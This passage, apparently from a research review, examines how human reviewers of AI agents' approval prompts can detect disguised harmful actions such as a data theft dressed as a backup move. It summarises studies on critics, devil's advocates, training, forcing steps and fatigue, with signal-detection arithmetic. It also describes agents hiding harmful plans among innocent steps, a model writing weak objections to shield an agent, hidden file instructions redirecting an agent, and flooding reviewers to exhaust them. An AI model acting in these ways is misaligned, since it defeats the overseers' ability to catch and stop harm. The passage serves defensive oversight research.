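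Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, highly trusting people who always saw them did worse than people who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine objections less closely when they always appear. A reviewer who sees "this could be a theft" on 50 prompts in a row would probably stop reading it.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down rather than from the objections. On the science questions, making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced their reliance on wrong answers, without giving them anything new to read.

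The main reason to doubt that these gains would carry over to agents is that the researchers counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The counter-explanation therefore supported people who already had another answer in mind. The results don't cover a reviewer who sees the backup job as just a backup and so agrees with the agent from the start.

It would also be hard to know when a reviewer's trust is too high. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but their estimates often failed to identify moments of high trust, so they had to ask participants after every problem. Participants also learned whether the AI had been right each time, which reviewers of agents seldom do. A company might do better to decide when to show the suspicious reading based on what the action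 could damage, such as when an agent proposes to switch off an alert or send data somewhere new.

In this experiment and in Recchia and colleagues' study, participants committed to an answer before they saw any objection. Neither study tested the opposite order. Reviewers who decide first might think of something the AI missed, but they may also defend the decision they have already made. Deciding first also takes longer, so reviewers seem unlikely to do it for routine prompts.

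### Devil's advocates in group decisions

A group may decide together on a high-stakes change, such as giving an agent access to all of a company's backups. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, added a chatbot to group discussions. Their 350 participants, in 120 small groups, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw an AI model's prediction and discussed the case with the group.

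In most groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It challenged either the AI model's prediction or the group's majority view. In some groups it asked three questions at the start and then stayed out of the discussion, while in others it replied to people throughout.

Only one version of the chatbot, which challenged the AI's prediction and kept replying, made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a chatbot, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.047). The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant the AI model was trained on. None of the chatbots significantly reduced groups' reliance on the AI's wrong predictions, which is the improvement agent oversight most needs.

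This version also had drawbacks. Its groups talked for much longer, and their members rated their own performance lowest even though the groups were the most accurate. Compared with people in groups without a chatbot, they also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused some discomfort. A team that felt this way about its reviews might well switch the chatbot off, even if it was helping.

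Participants sometimes ignored the chatbot when it repeated itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". They also made fun of it for raising information that wasn't in the defendant's file. They couldn't look that information up, but reviewers of agents often can. The agent's log doesn't show who owns the storage location either, so it would be useful for a chatbot to keep asking about it.

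*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. An AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages. Members rated their satisfaction with the discussion 5.55 out of 7 with the AI and 5.10 without it, and they were also happier with the outcome. Their workload rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

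The researchers didn't measure whether the groups made better decisions. One senior member found the AI useful at first but later "tended to ignore it". A junior member felt less isolated, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Such support could matter when a junior engineer has doubts about an agent and everyone else wants the job finished.

However, it may be a mistake to have the AI pass on the junior member's doubts. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 24 groups, in which junior members could privately send objections to an AI that reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI wrote its own counterarguments instead, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved,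 as in the smaller study.

### Critics and judges that are both AI

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at how a judge uses an objection. Their judges were AI models, so the analogy with human reviewers is weaker here. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle was correct. The judge read the stronger model's defense of its answer and, in some trials, also read a response from a critic, which could agree or disagree.

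Judges that heard only the proposer were more likely to endorse its answer, whether or not it was right. On the logic puzzles, judges made mistakes mostly because they adopted the proposer's framing of the problem. A reviewer who asks only whether a backup move needs an account has adopted the agent's framing in much the same way.

In three of the five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judges did less checking of their own.

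In one of those pairings, Elasky and colleagues looked at the verdicts that the judge got right. The judge had checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of them when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. It summarised the critic's objection as testimony when it should have checked it. People might do the same with an adversarial reading, particularly if they assume that an AI that has read the whole log must have checked everything.

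A full debate had no measurable benefit over a single critique. For an approval prompt, that favours one short reading over a conversation. Chiang and colleagues' only significant gain came from a chatbot that kept replying, but it was part of a group discussion that was happening anyway.

The critic in this study could find faults in the proposer's answers even though both were the same model, so a company might get useful readings from the model that runs its agent. But the proposer's faults were honest mistakes, and none of these experiments tested a writer that was trying to protect the agent. If the model had come up with the harmful plan, it might write a weak suspicious reading and a very reassuring harmless one. If the plan came from instructions hidden in a file, any AI that read the same file might follow them too. It would probably be safer to use a different model and give it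 a record of what the agent did, without the agent's explanations or the contents of files from outside the company.

### A fluent accusation against anything

The main objection to adversarial readings is that a capable model can write one about any action. Suppose an agent corrects a spelling mistake in an error message. An AI could point out that a security program may be searching for the misspelled version, so correcting it would hide future attacks. This is possible but almost certainly irrelevant.

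If the AI has to write an accusation for every action, the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of harm. The reviewer may become more suspicious anyway, because the story is vivid. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan-approval experiment with 306 people in which an AI's fluent explanations led users to trust wrong predictions. Fluent accusations could presumably also create misplaced distrust. Suh and colleagues still recommend using AI as a devil's advocate against AI explanations, but they had not tested this.

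Letting the AI report that it has no particular concern would make its objections more informative. Elasky and colleagues' critics could do this, and they mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers rather than by inventing faults in correct ones. Suppose an AI objects to 80% of thefts and 10% of honest jobs, so that an objection is 8 times as likely when the job is a theft. If one job in 1,000 is a theft, an objection raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 0.8%, which might justify a quick check but not a refusal.

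The best reply to the objection is that a suspicious reading should name a fact the reviewer can check, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge how convincing the accusation is. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, participants usually recognised a defect once they had evidence that exposed it. Their main difficulty was knowing what to look for, which an AI could suggest.

Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this in a second study, and it didn't help. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on the same subjects as before, along with answers from GPT-4 that were right 75% of the time. Participants spent up to about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For one Lojban translation, the list suggested finding out exactly what two of the words meant.

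People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. Experts had confirmed that, whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on the list was likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. But often fewer than half of the six items were useful, and participants didn't know which ones. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

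This is a serious warning for anyone who expects AI-written checks to solve the problem, though Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested. A question about surgery or contract law can remain difficult after a non-expert has looked up the relevant facts. The owner of a storage location is much easier to establish, and the answer bears directly on whether to approve the copy. It therefore seems sensible to give reviewers one decisive check rather than six of mixed value. For the backup job, the reading might be:

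> The log does not show who owns the new storage location. If the company owns or rents it, this is probably an ordinary backup move. If not, the copy would give the company's data to an outsider. The reviewer can check this before approving by looking for the location in the company's billing records.

This version sends the reviewer to a record outside the log and explains what each result would mean, without accusing the agent of anything.

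Naming a fact to check doesn't fully answer the objection, because a capable model can invent a pointless check for any action. For example, the reviewer of the corrected error message could spend an hour finding out whether any security program searches for the old spelling. A company could drop the kinds of check that never find a problem, but thefts are so rare that even a good check might find nothing for years. Planted cases like those suggested for training would show sooner which checks work.

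## Do these methods improve detection or only raise suspicion?

The hit rate alone can't show whether a reviewer has become better at recognising thefts or just refuses more often. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing the reviewer's decisions on harmful and harmless cases.

Signal detection theory assumes that every action makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Harmful actions cause more suspicion on average than honest ones, but the levels overlap, so an unusual backup can cause more suspicion than a theft that looks routine. The reviewer flags an action when their suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold.

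d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The inverse normal function, z, turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who flags harmful and harmless actions at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0, whether that rate is high or low. A criterion of 0 means the reviewer misses harmful actions at the same rate as they flag harmless ones, and a higher criterion means they are more reluctant to flag anything.

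### Twice the catches with the same skill

In this invented example, a reviewer takes a course in imagining alternative plans. The reviewer's starting hit rate is close to that of Anthropic's testers. Before and after the course, the reviewer checks 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 14% | 32% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 10% |
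| Sensitivity | −1.08 − (−1.88) = 0.80 | −0.47 − (−1.28) = 0.81 |
| Response criterion | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Harmful actions caught | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| False alarms | 300 | 999 |

The course more than doubles the reviewer's hit rate but makes the reviewer no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Counting only catches would therefore overstate its benefit, because each extra catch comes with almost 400 extra false alarms. That might still be a good trade if a theft would be ruinous, but a company could get the same result much more cheaply by telling the reviewer to refuse more often.

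Few experiments on the remedies described so far measured both rates. In two that did, the devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* had an effect much like that of the course in this example, while Elasky and colleagues' AI critics seem to have improved detection in three of five pairings. The experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses mostly measured probabilities or bias, so they don't directly show whether the method improves detection or only raises suspicion.

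The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally widely for harmful and harmless actions. If it doesn't, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to rate their suspicion on a scale, then plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher rating than a random harmless one.

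### Ten chances to object

An agent's plan usually has many steps, so the reviewer gets many chances to object. If the reviewer judges each of ten steps independently and has a chance p of flagging each one, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Reviewing more steps therefore helps catch harmful plans but also makes harmless plans more likely to be flagged.

The table applies the example's rates to ten-step plans. Each cell gives the figure from before the course, then the figure from after it.

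| Situation | Reviewer flags a harmful plan | Reviewer flags a harmless plan |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of the harmful plan looks suspicious, and the reviewer judges each step afresh | 78%, then 98% | 26%, then 65% |
| Only one step of the harmful plan looks suspicious, and the reviewer judges each step afresh | 35%, then 74% | 26%, then 65% |
| The reviewer's first interpretation settles all ten steps | 14%, then 32% | 3%, then 10% |

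If every harmful step looks suspicious, ten judgments are much better than one, although after the course the reviewer interrupts about two-thirds of harmless plans at least once. But someone disguising a plan will try to keep suspicious-looking steps to a minimum. With only one such step, the reviewer flags 74% of harmful plans and 65% of harmless ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.25. Many of the flags on harmful plans will also be for the wrong step.

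The last row describes a reviewer who decides at the first prompt that the agent is moving a backup and interprets everything afterwards on that assumption. This reviewer's ten clicks reflect only one judgment. Most people probably fall somewhere between this and judging each step afresh.

In the backup example, each step fits an honest job as well as it fits a theft, so a reviewer who judged the steps one at a time would flag thefts and real backup moves equally often, no matter how many steps there were.

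### Police officers and liars

Police training is a clear case of a method that raises suspicion without improving detection. *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) compared 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario with 20 students trained in interrogation techniques and 20 untrained students. Each person watched a video of eight suspects denying a crime and decided who was lying. Four of the suspects were guilty.

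People with more training and experience were more likely to call a suspect deceitful, but no better at telling liars from truthful people. The investigators were also more confident than either group of students. Meissner and Kassin found the same "investigator bias" when they reviewed earlier research.

Police officers differ from students in many ways besides experience, so the comparison between them can't show what caused the bias. The evidence on training is a little stronger. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment with the same taped interviews, in which some observers learned the Reid technique, a method of judging deception that many American police forces use. These observers were less accurate and more confident than untrained ones.

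Kassin and colleagues also tried telling police officers how many of the confessions in front of them were true. This removed the officers' bias towards guilt but didn't make them more accurate, which shows that the criterion can change without a change in sensitivity. By analogy, telling reviewers that only one backup job in 1,000 is a theft might reduce their false alarms, but it wouldn't help them recognise the theft.

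Training to detect deception looks better across the wider literature. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues combined 30 controlled studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016) and found that training improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the eleven studies that allowed separate analysis of lies and truths, trained people were better than untrained people at recognising lies, by 0.42 standard deviations, and about as good at recognising truths. Recognising more lies with about the same number of false alarms means higher sensitivity, so training can do more than make people suspicious.

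The effect of training seems to depend on what it teaches. Courses about what people say worked better than courses about their body language or tone of voice. Hauch and colleagues found that teaching signs of honesty instead of signs of lying improved only the recognition of truths. A course for reviewers should therefore probably cover both the signs of theft and the signs of an honest backup move, such as a storage contract that the company signed before the agent started.

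Good training can't make up for poor evidence. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a set of meta-analyses, concludes that people are bad at detecting lies mainly because liars and truthful people behave so similarly, and that they rarely rely on the wrong cues. The paper suggests that making liars and truthful people behave more differently would improve detection more readily than teaching people which cues to watch. A reviewer has an advantage here, because the theft and the backup move can differ in who owns the storage even if every prompt looks the same.

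### Phishing emails

Spotting phishing emails, which are designed to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, is closer to reviewing approval prompts. Most emails are legitimate, the reader decides quickly, and the dangerous ones look like ordinary business emails.

In *Stop the Clock* (2025), Schöni, Strohmeier and colleagues taught 117 people how phishers use fear, urgency, happiness and confusion to stop victims thinking. Some only read about these tactics, while others also played with pictures of them, for example by hitting a ticking clock to stop it. Before and after the training, everyone sorted 25 emails, 10 of which were phishing.

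Participants recognised 67% of the phishing emails before the training, 89% after it and 85% three weeks later. They wrongly rejected about a third of the genuine emails before the training and fewer after it. Because both kinds of error became less common, participants must have become better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones.

The researchers also put emotional pressure into some of the genuine emails. A participant who learned only to reject anything urgent would have rejected those too, so the test could distinguish better detection from general suspicion. Its main weakness is that every group received some training, and practice at sorting emails may account for part of the gain. Phishing was also far more common in the test than in most inboxes.

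Another phishing study, *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, reports the mistake that this design guarded against. People in every training group were too suspicious of genuine messages. One participant rejected a real email from a mayor's office because it used "authority", a tactic that phishers also use. A reviewer who learns that thieves silence alerts could make the same mistake by treating every silenced alert as a theft.

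Participants in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because their ability to recognise phishing was limited. Martin (2019), in *Phishing in Dark Waters*, evaluated training at the Texas Department of Transportation and found that informing employees made them less susceptible, while trying to frighten them did not. The informational training also affected sensitivity and response bias differently, so a single susceptibility score would have hidden part of the change.

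### Learning to think like a liar

Games about misinformation come closest to teaching people to imagine a harmful plan. In *Bad News*, the player spreads fake news using manipulative techniques, which is meant to help them recognise those techniques later. In studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, players usually rated the reliability of news items before and after playing. Players gave fake news lower ratings afterwards, and many researchers took this as evidence that the games worked.

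Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used ROC curves to reanalyse studies of games designed to help people spot fake news. They found that the games mostly made people more likely to call any news false, without making them better at telling true from fake. They warn that the games may be counterproductive, since people who distrust accurate news are not better informed.

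This result is the most worrying one for anyone who wants to train reviewers to think like a thief. Fake news does use the techniques taught in the games, but true news can also be emotional or one-sided. Similarly, a reviewer who has practised stealing backups on paper will see that a thief needs an account and a storage location, but everyone else who moves a backup needs them too.

The evidence that feedback solves the problem is mixed. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, report that adding exercises with feedback to inoculation games improved people's ability to tell true from false. But Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, found no significant benefit from practice at sorting true and fake news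 with feedback. Their experiment had 282 participants and included a group who played *Bad News*. The review *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the games improve judgment or spread general scepticism.

### Code reviewers told to look for security flaws

A short instruction had a much larger effect in an experiment on software developers. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review 160 lines of code for registering website users. The code had two security flaws. It could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

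Some developers did an ordinary review. The others read a definition of a vulnerability and learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Some of them also had a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items that all applied to this code.

| What developers received | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
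| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this figure is an odds ratio. Across all the groups that received the instruction, the chance of finding each flaw rose from about 12% to 54%, which is about four and a half times as high.

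The checklists made no significant difference, although both had items that pointed to the two flaws. A few developers ignored the checklist or read it only after their review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it, including one who considered the password protection and thought MD5 was a good choice. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study also gained nothing from GPT-4's list of things to look up.

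Many developers who missed the password in the log said they had been checking something other than security, such as the code's readability. The instruction probably helped by changing what they looked for. An equivalent instruction for the backup job would be "check whether this could send data outside the company", which names a kind of harm without requiring the reviewer to invent a whole plan.

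Everyone in the experiment reviewed the same flawed code, however, and the researchers didn't report false alarms. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement was better detection. Imagine that the developers had also reviewed a clean version of the code, and that those without the instruction had reported a security flaw in it 5% of the time. Whether the instruction improved sensitivity to the weak password protection would depend on how the other developers treated the clean code:

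| False alarms with the instruction | Sensitivity without it | Sensitivity with it | What the instruction did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.85 | 1.92 | Improved detection |
| 29% | 0.85 | 0.85 | Only raised suspicion |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.28 | Raised suspicion and made detection worse |

The hit rates are the same in all three rows, so any study that shows people only harmful cases can't distinguish between the three possibilities. Anthropic's tester study has the same limitation.

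The developers in Braz and colleagues' study had to identify the actual flaw, which someone who merely objects to everything can't do, so at least some of the improvement is likely to be real. Approval prompts are a weaker test, because a reviewer who refuses a theft for a completely mistaken reason still scores a hit.

### People approving an agent's actions

No known experiment has tested these methods on reviewers of AI agents. However, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured reviewers' hits and false alarms while testing what an approval prompt should show.

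Many of their scenarios involve harm that a reviewer can't see in a single step. In one, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, but the harm depends on what went into the file several steps earlier.

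The 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and another saw the action's exact details. A third saw those details with the user's original instructions and a full log. The last group saw the same facts as the third, but a "consent ledger" connected them in one statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The ledger never said whether this broke the user's rules. Pooling each group's decisions gives these figures:

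| What reviewers saw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Response criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consent ledger | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with more information seem to have become better at recognising harm and also readier to object. Each group had only 20 people, so the estimates of sensitivity are rough. Giving reviewers more facts accounted for most of the increase in harmful actions caught. Connecting the facts may have helped further, but the difference between the ledger and the log could be due to chance. After adjustment, the ledger reduced approvals of harmful actions by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8.

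The ledger was no better than the log in the cases most like a disguised plan. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful actions with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

A longer record may also have drawbacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, describes two ways a long account of someone's work could affect a judge. The account could be so convincing that errors become harder to catch, which would lower sensitivity. Or each extra step could give the judge something else to doubt, which would lower the criterion and cause more false alarms.

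Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that produces the ledger's statements, and the results illustrate the difference between suspicion and detection. With access to the user's original restrictions, the software caught 69 of 80 harmful actions whose harm depended on earlier steps and raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless ones. Without those restrictions, it could react only to actions that seemed sensitive in general, and it caught 30 harmful actions and raised 15 false alerts. A reviewer who knows that the user said "summary totals only" can check an action against that restriction instead of relying on a general wariness of attachments.

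Half of the actions in the study were harmful, a much higher share than normal. If reviewers using the ledger kept the same hit and false-alarm rates while checking 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, they would catch seven or eight of the harmful actions and hold up about 1,400 harmless ones. In practice, they would probably become less willing to object after seeing hundreds of harmless requests, so both numbers would fall.

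The same design could test these methods. Researchers could give three groups of reviewers the same information in the prompt, then ask one group to name another plan that would produce the same action, ask the second only to be careful, and give the third no instruction. As with planted cases, some of the harmless cases should look odd, because a reviewer who has only become more suspicious will refuse those too.

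Such a test would need more than six harmful and six harmless cases per person to measure each reviewer's sensitivity. Someone who catches all six harmful cases has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a standard correction for this. The correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the number of cases, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. With so few cases, one different answer would still change a reviewer's score greatly.

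## What do the extra steps cost, and when are they worth it?

Even if a test showed that one of these methods improves detection, a company would still have to decide whether the improvement justified the extra time and attention, the delayed work and the annoyance.

Time is the easiest burden to measure. In experiments described earlier, people took about four minutes to find an error in a web agent's work and about half an hour to fill in a matrix of competing hypotheses. A reviewer who spent four minutes on each of 50 prompts would need more than three hours.

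Supervision also takes a lot of attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Most (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The paper also cites an earlier study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

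How much a delay matters depends on who is waiting. A backup move may be able to wait a day without harm, but delaying the repair of a broken website could be expensive. Annoyance matters too, because users can switch off permission prompts. Some Claude Code users already start sessions that way, and a tedious extra question could persuade others to do the same.

### Making people think before they accept advice

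Researchers have studied this trade-off using cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt people's habit of accepting a suggestion without much thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice with reasons, and 75% of its advice was right.

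Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to ask for it, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. The table combines these three forcing steps because their results did not differ significantly.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
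| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to accept a wrong ingredient, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. On a stricter measure that also counted the replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people with a forcing step did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which would have cancelled most of the gain. That loss could be due to chance, but even a small loss would matter when reviewing agents, because almost all of an agent's actions are harmless, whereas the simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

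Participants rated systems with forcing steps as more complex than those without (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). The more people liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a review method. The steps seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

None of these steps asked people why the AI might be wrong, so the experiment shows the effect of interrupting people but doesn't test the effect of imagining another plan. Later results for various remedies are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing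 steps did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

A forcing step may also make reviewers rely more on the AI in decisions that don't include it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's. They relied on the AI more when they didn't have to, possibly because writing their own had been too much effort. A company that adds a question to a few prompts should therefore watch whether reviewers become careless about the rest.

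Making a check easier may work better than asking reviewers to think harder. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies of 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. By analogy, linking the approval prompt to the storage location's billing record might help more than telling reviewers to think harder.

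### A reviewer who gets tired

Reviewing more actions can make an agent less safe if it wears the reviewer out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with software that gives every proposed action a risk score. The software allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. After ℓ reviews, the person's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

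where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to that point. Their chance of catching one falls to 70% by the 40th review and stays at 20% from the 65th.

Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions. At first this improves safety, because the reviewer sees dangerous actions that the software would have allowed. Eventually, though, most of the additional actions are harmless, and reviewing them only tires the reviewer. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge.

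| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people. Safety rises and then falls because Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, so 64% isn't a suitable target for ordinary work. The formula also leaves out rest breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's testers did get worse during a session, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even near the start.

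The assumption about tiredness changes the advice completely. When Turan ignored it and weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent the reviewer almost everything.

Asking for an alternative plan could use up the reviewer's capacity sooner. If each request took as much attention as five ordinary reviews, a reviewer with the capacity for 25 ordinary reviews could handle only five requests. An attacker could also tire a reviewer by generating harmless requests.

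Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the longer term, because people who supervise agents get less practice at the work itself and so become worse at spotting mistakes in it. If developers then train agents on tired reviewers' approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim. The position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and doesn't measure how reviewers of agents change over time.

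Mitchell and colleagues recommend rest breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They would also separate the reviewer from whoever benefits from an approval. They would add friction only at carefully chosen moments. Turan's model supports this limit, because a question on every prompt would tire the reviewers it was meant to keep alert.

### How developers ration their attention

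Developers already decide where to look closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed what it produced, but they rarely watched it work. To save time, they skimmed, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. Trusting it on unfamiliar subjects is a particular problem for detecting a disguised plan, because detection depends on knowing the subject.

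In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Some of the developers they observed did something else while the agent ran, and one said he might watch YouTube. On Reddit, developers described putting more effort into the plan so they could supervise less later.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar action quickly can be reasonable.

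Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. A company probably can't rely on warnings alone to make reviewers look harder.

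### A break-even sum

An extra step is worth its cost if

extra harmful actions caught × harm avoided by each catch > minutes added × number of reviews × cost per minute + extra false alarms × cost of each

In an invented example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions a month, one of which is harmful. Naming another plan takes the reviewer two minutes, at $1 a minute. It raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by two, and each false alarm costs $30 in delayed work. The company can ask for another plan on every action, or only on the 100 irreversible ones, which have a 50% chance of including the harmful action.

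| | Every action | 100 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful actions caught per month | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost of reviewing time | $20,000 | $200 |
| Cost of extra false alarms | $6,000 (about 200) | $60 (about 2) |
| Total cost | $26,000 | $260 |
| Harm each catch must avoid to break even | $130,000 | $2,600 |

If a theft would cost the company $1 million, both policies would be expected to save more than they cost. But extending the step from the 100 irreversible actions to the other 9,900 costs $25,740 more a month and catches only 0.1 more harmful actions, or about $257,000 per catch. It also adds 330 hours of work a month, enough for two full-time people.

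The table also leaves out reviewer fatigue. If fatigue from reviewing every action cut the gain in the hit rate from 20 points to 10, the company would catch 0.1 extra harmful actions a month. Having alert reviewers check only the irreversible actions could catch just as many at a hundredth of the cost.

The 100 actions are a better use of time because harm is 50 times as common among them, not because there are fewer of them. If they contained only 1% of the harmful actions, both policies would have the same break-even figure of $130,000. The company therefore has to choose carefully which actions get the extra steps. A rule that covers only deletions, for example, would miss the copying of the stolen backup, which the company can't undo.

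Concentrating on a few actions also leaves time for a slower check. If the reviewer spent ten minutes on each irreversible action, long enough to call whoever manages the company's storage, and caught no more than before, the break-even figure would still be only $10,600.

### Where to put the effort

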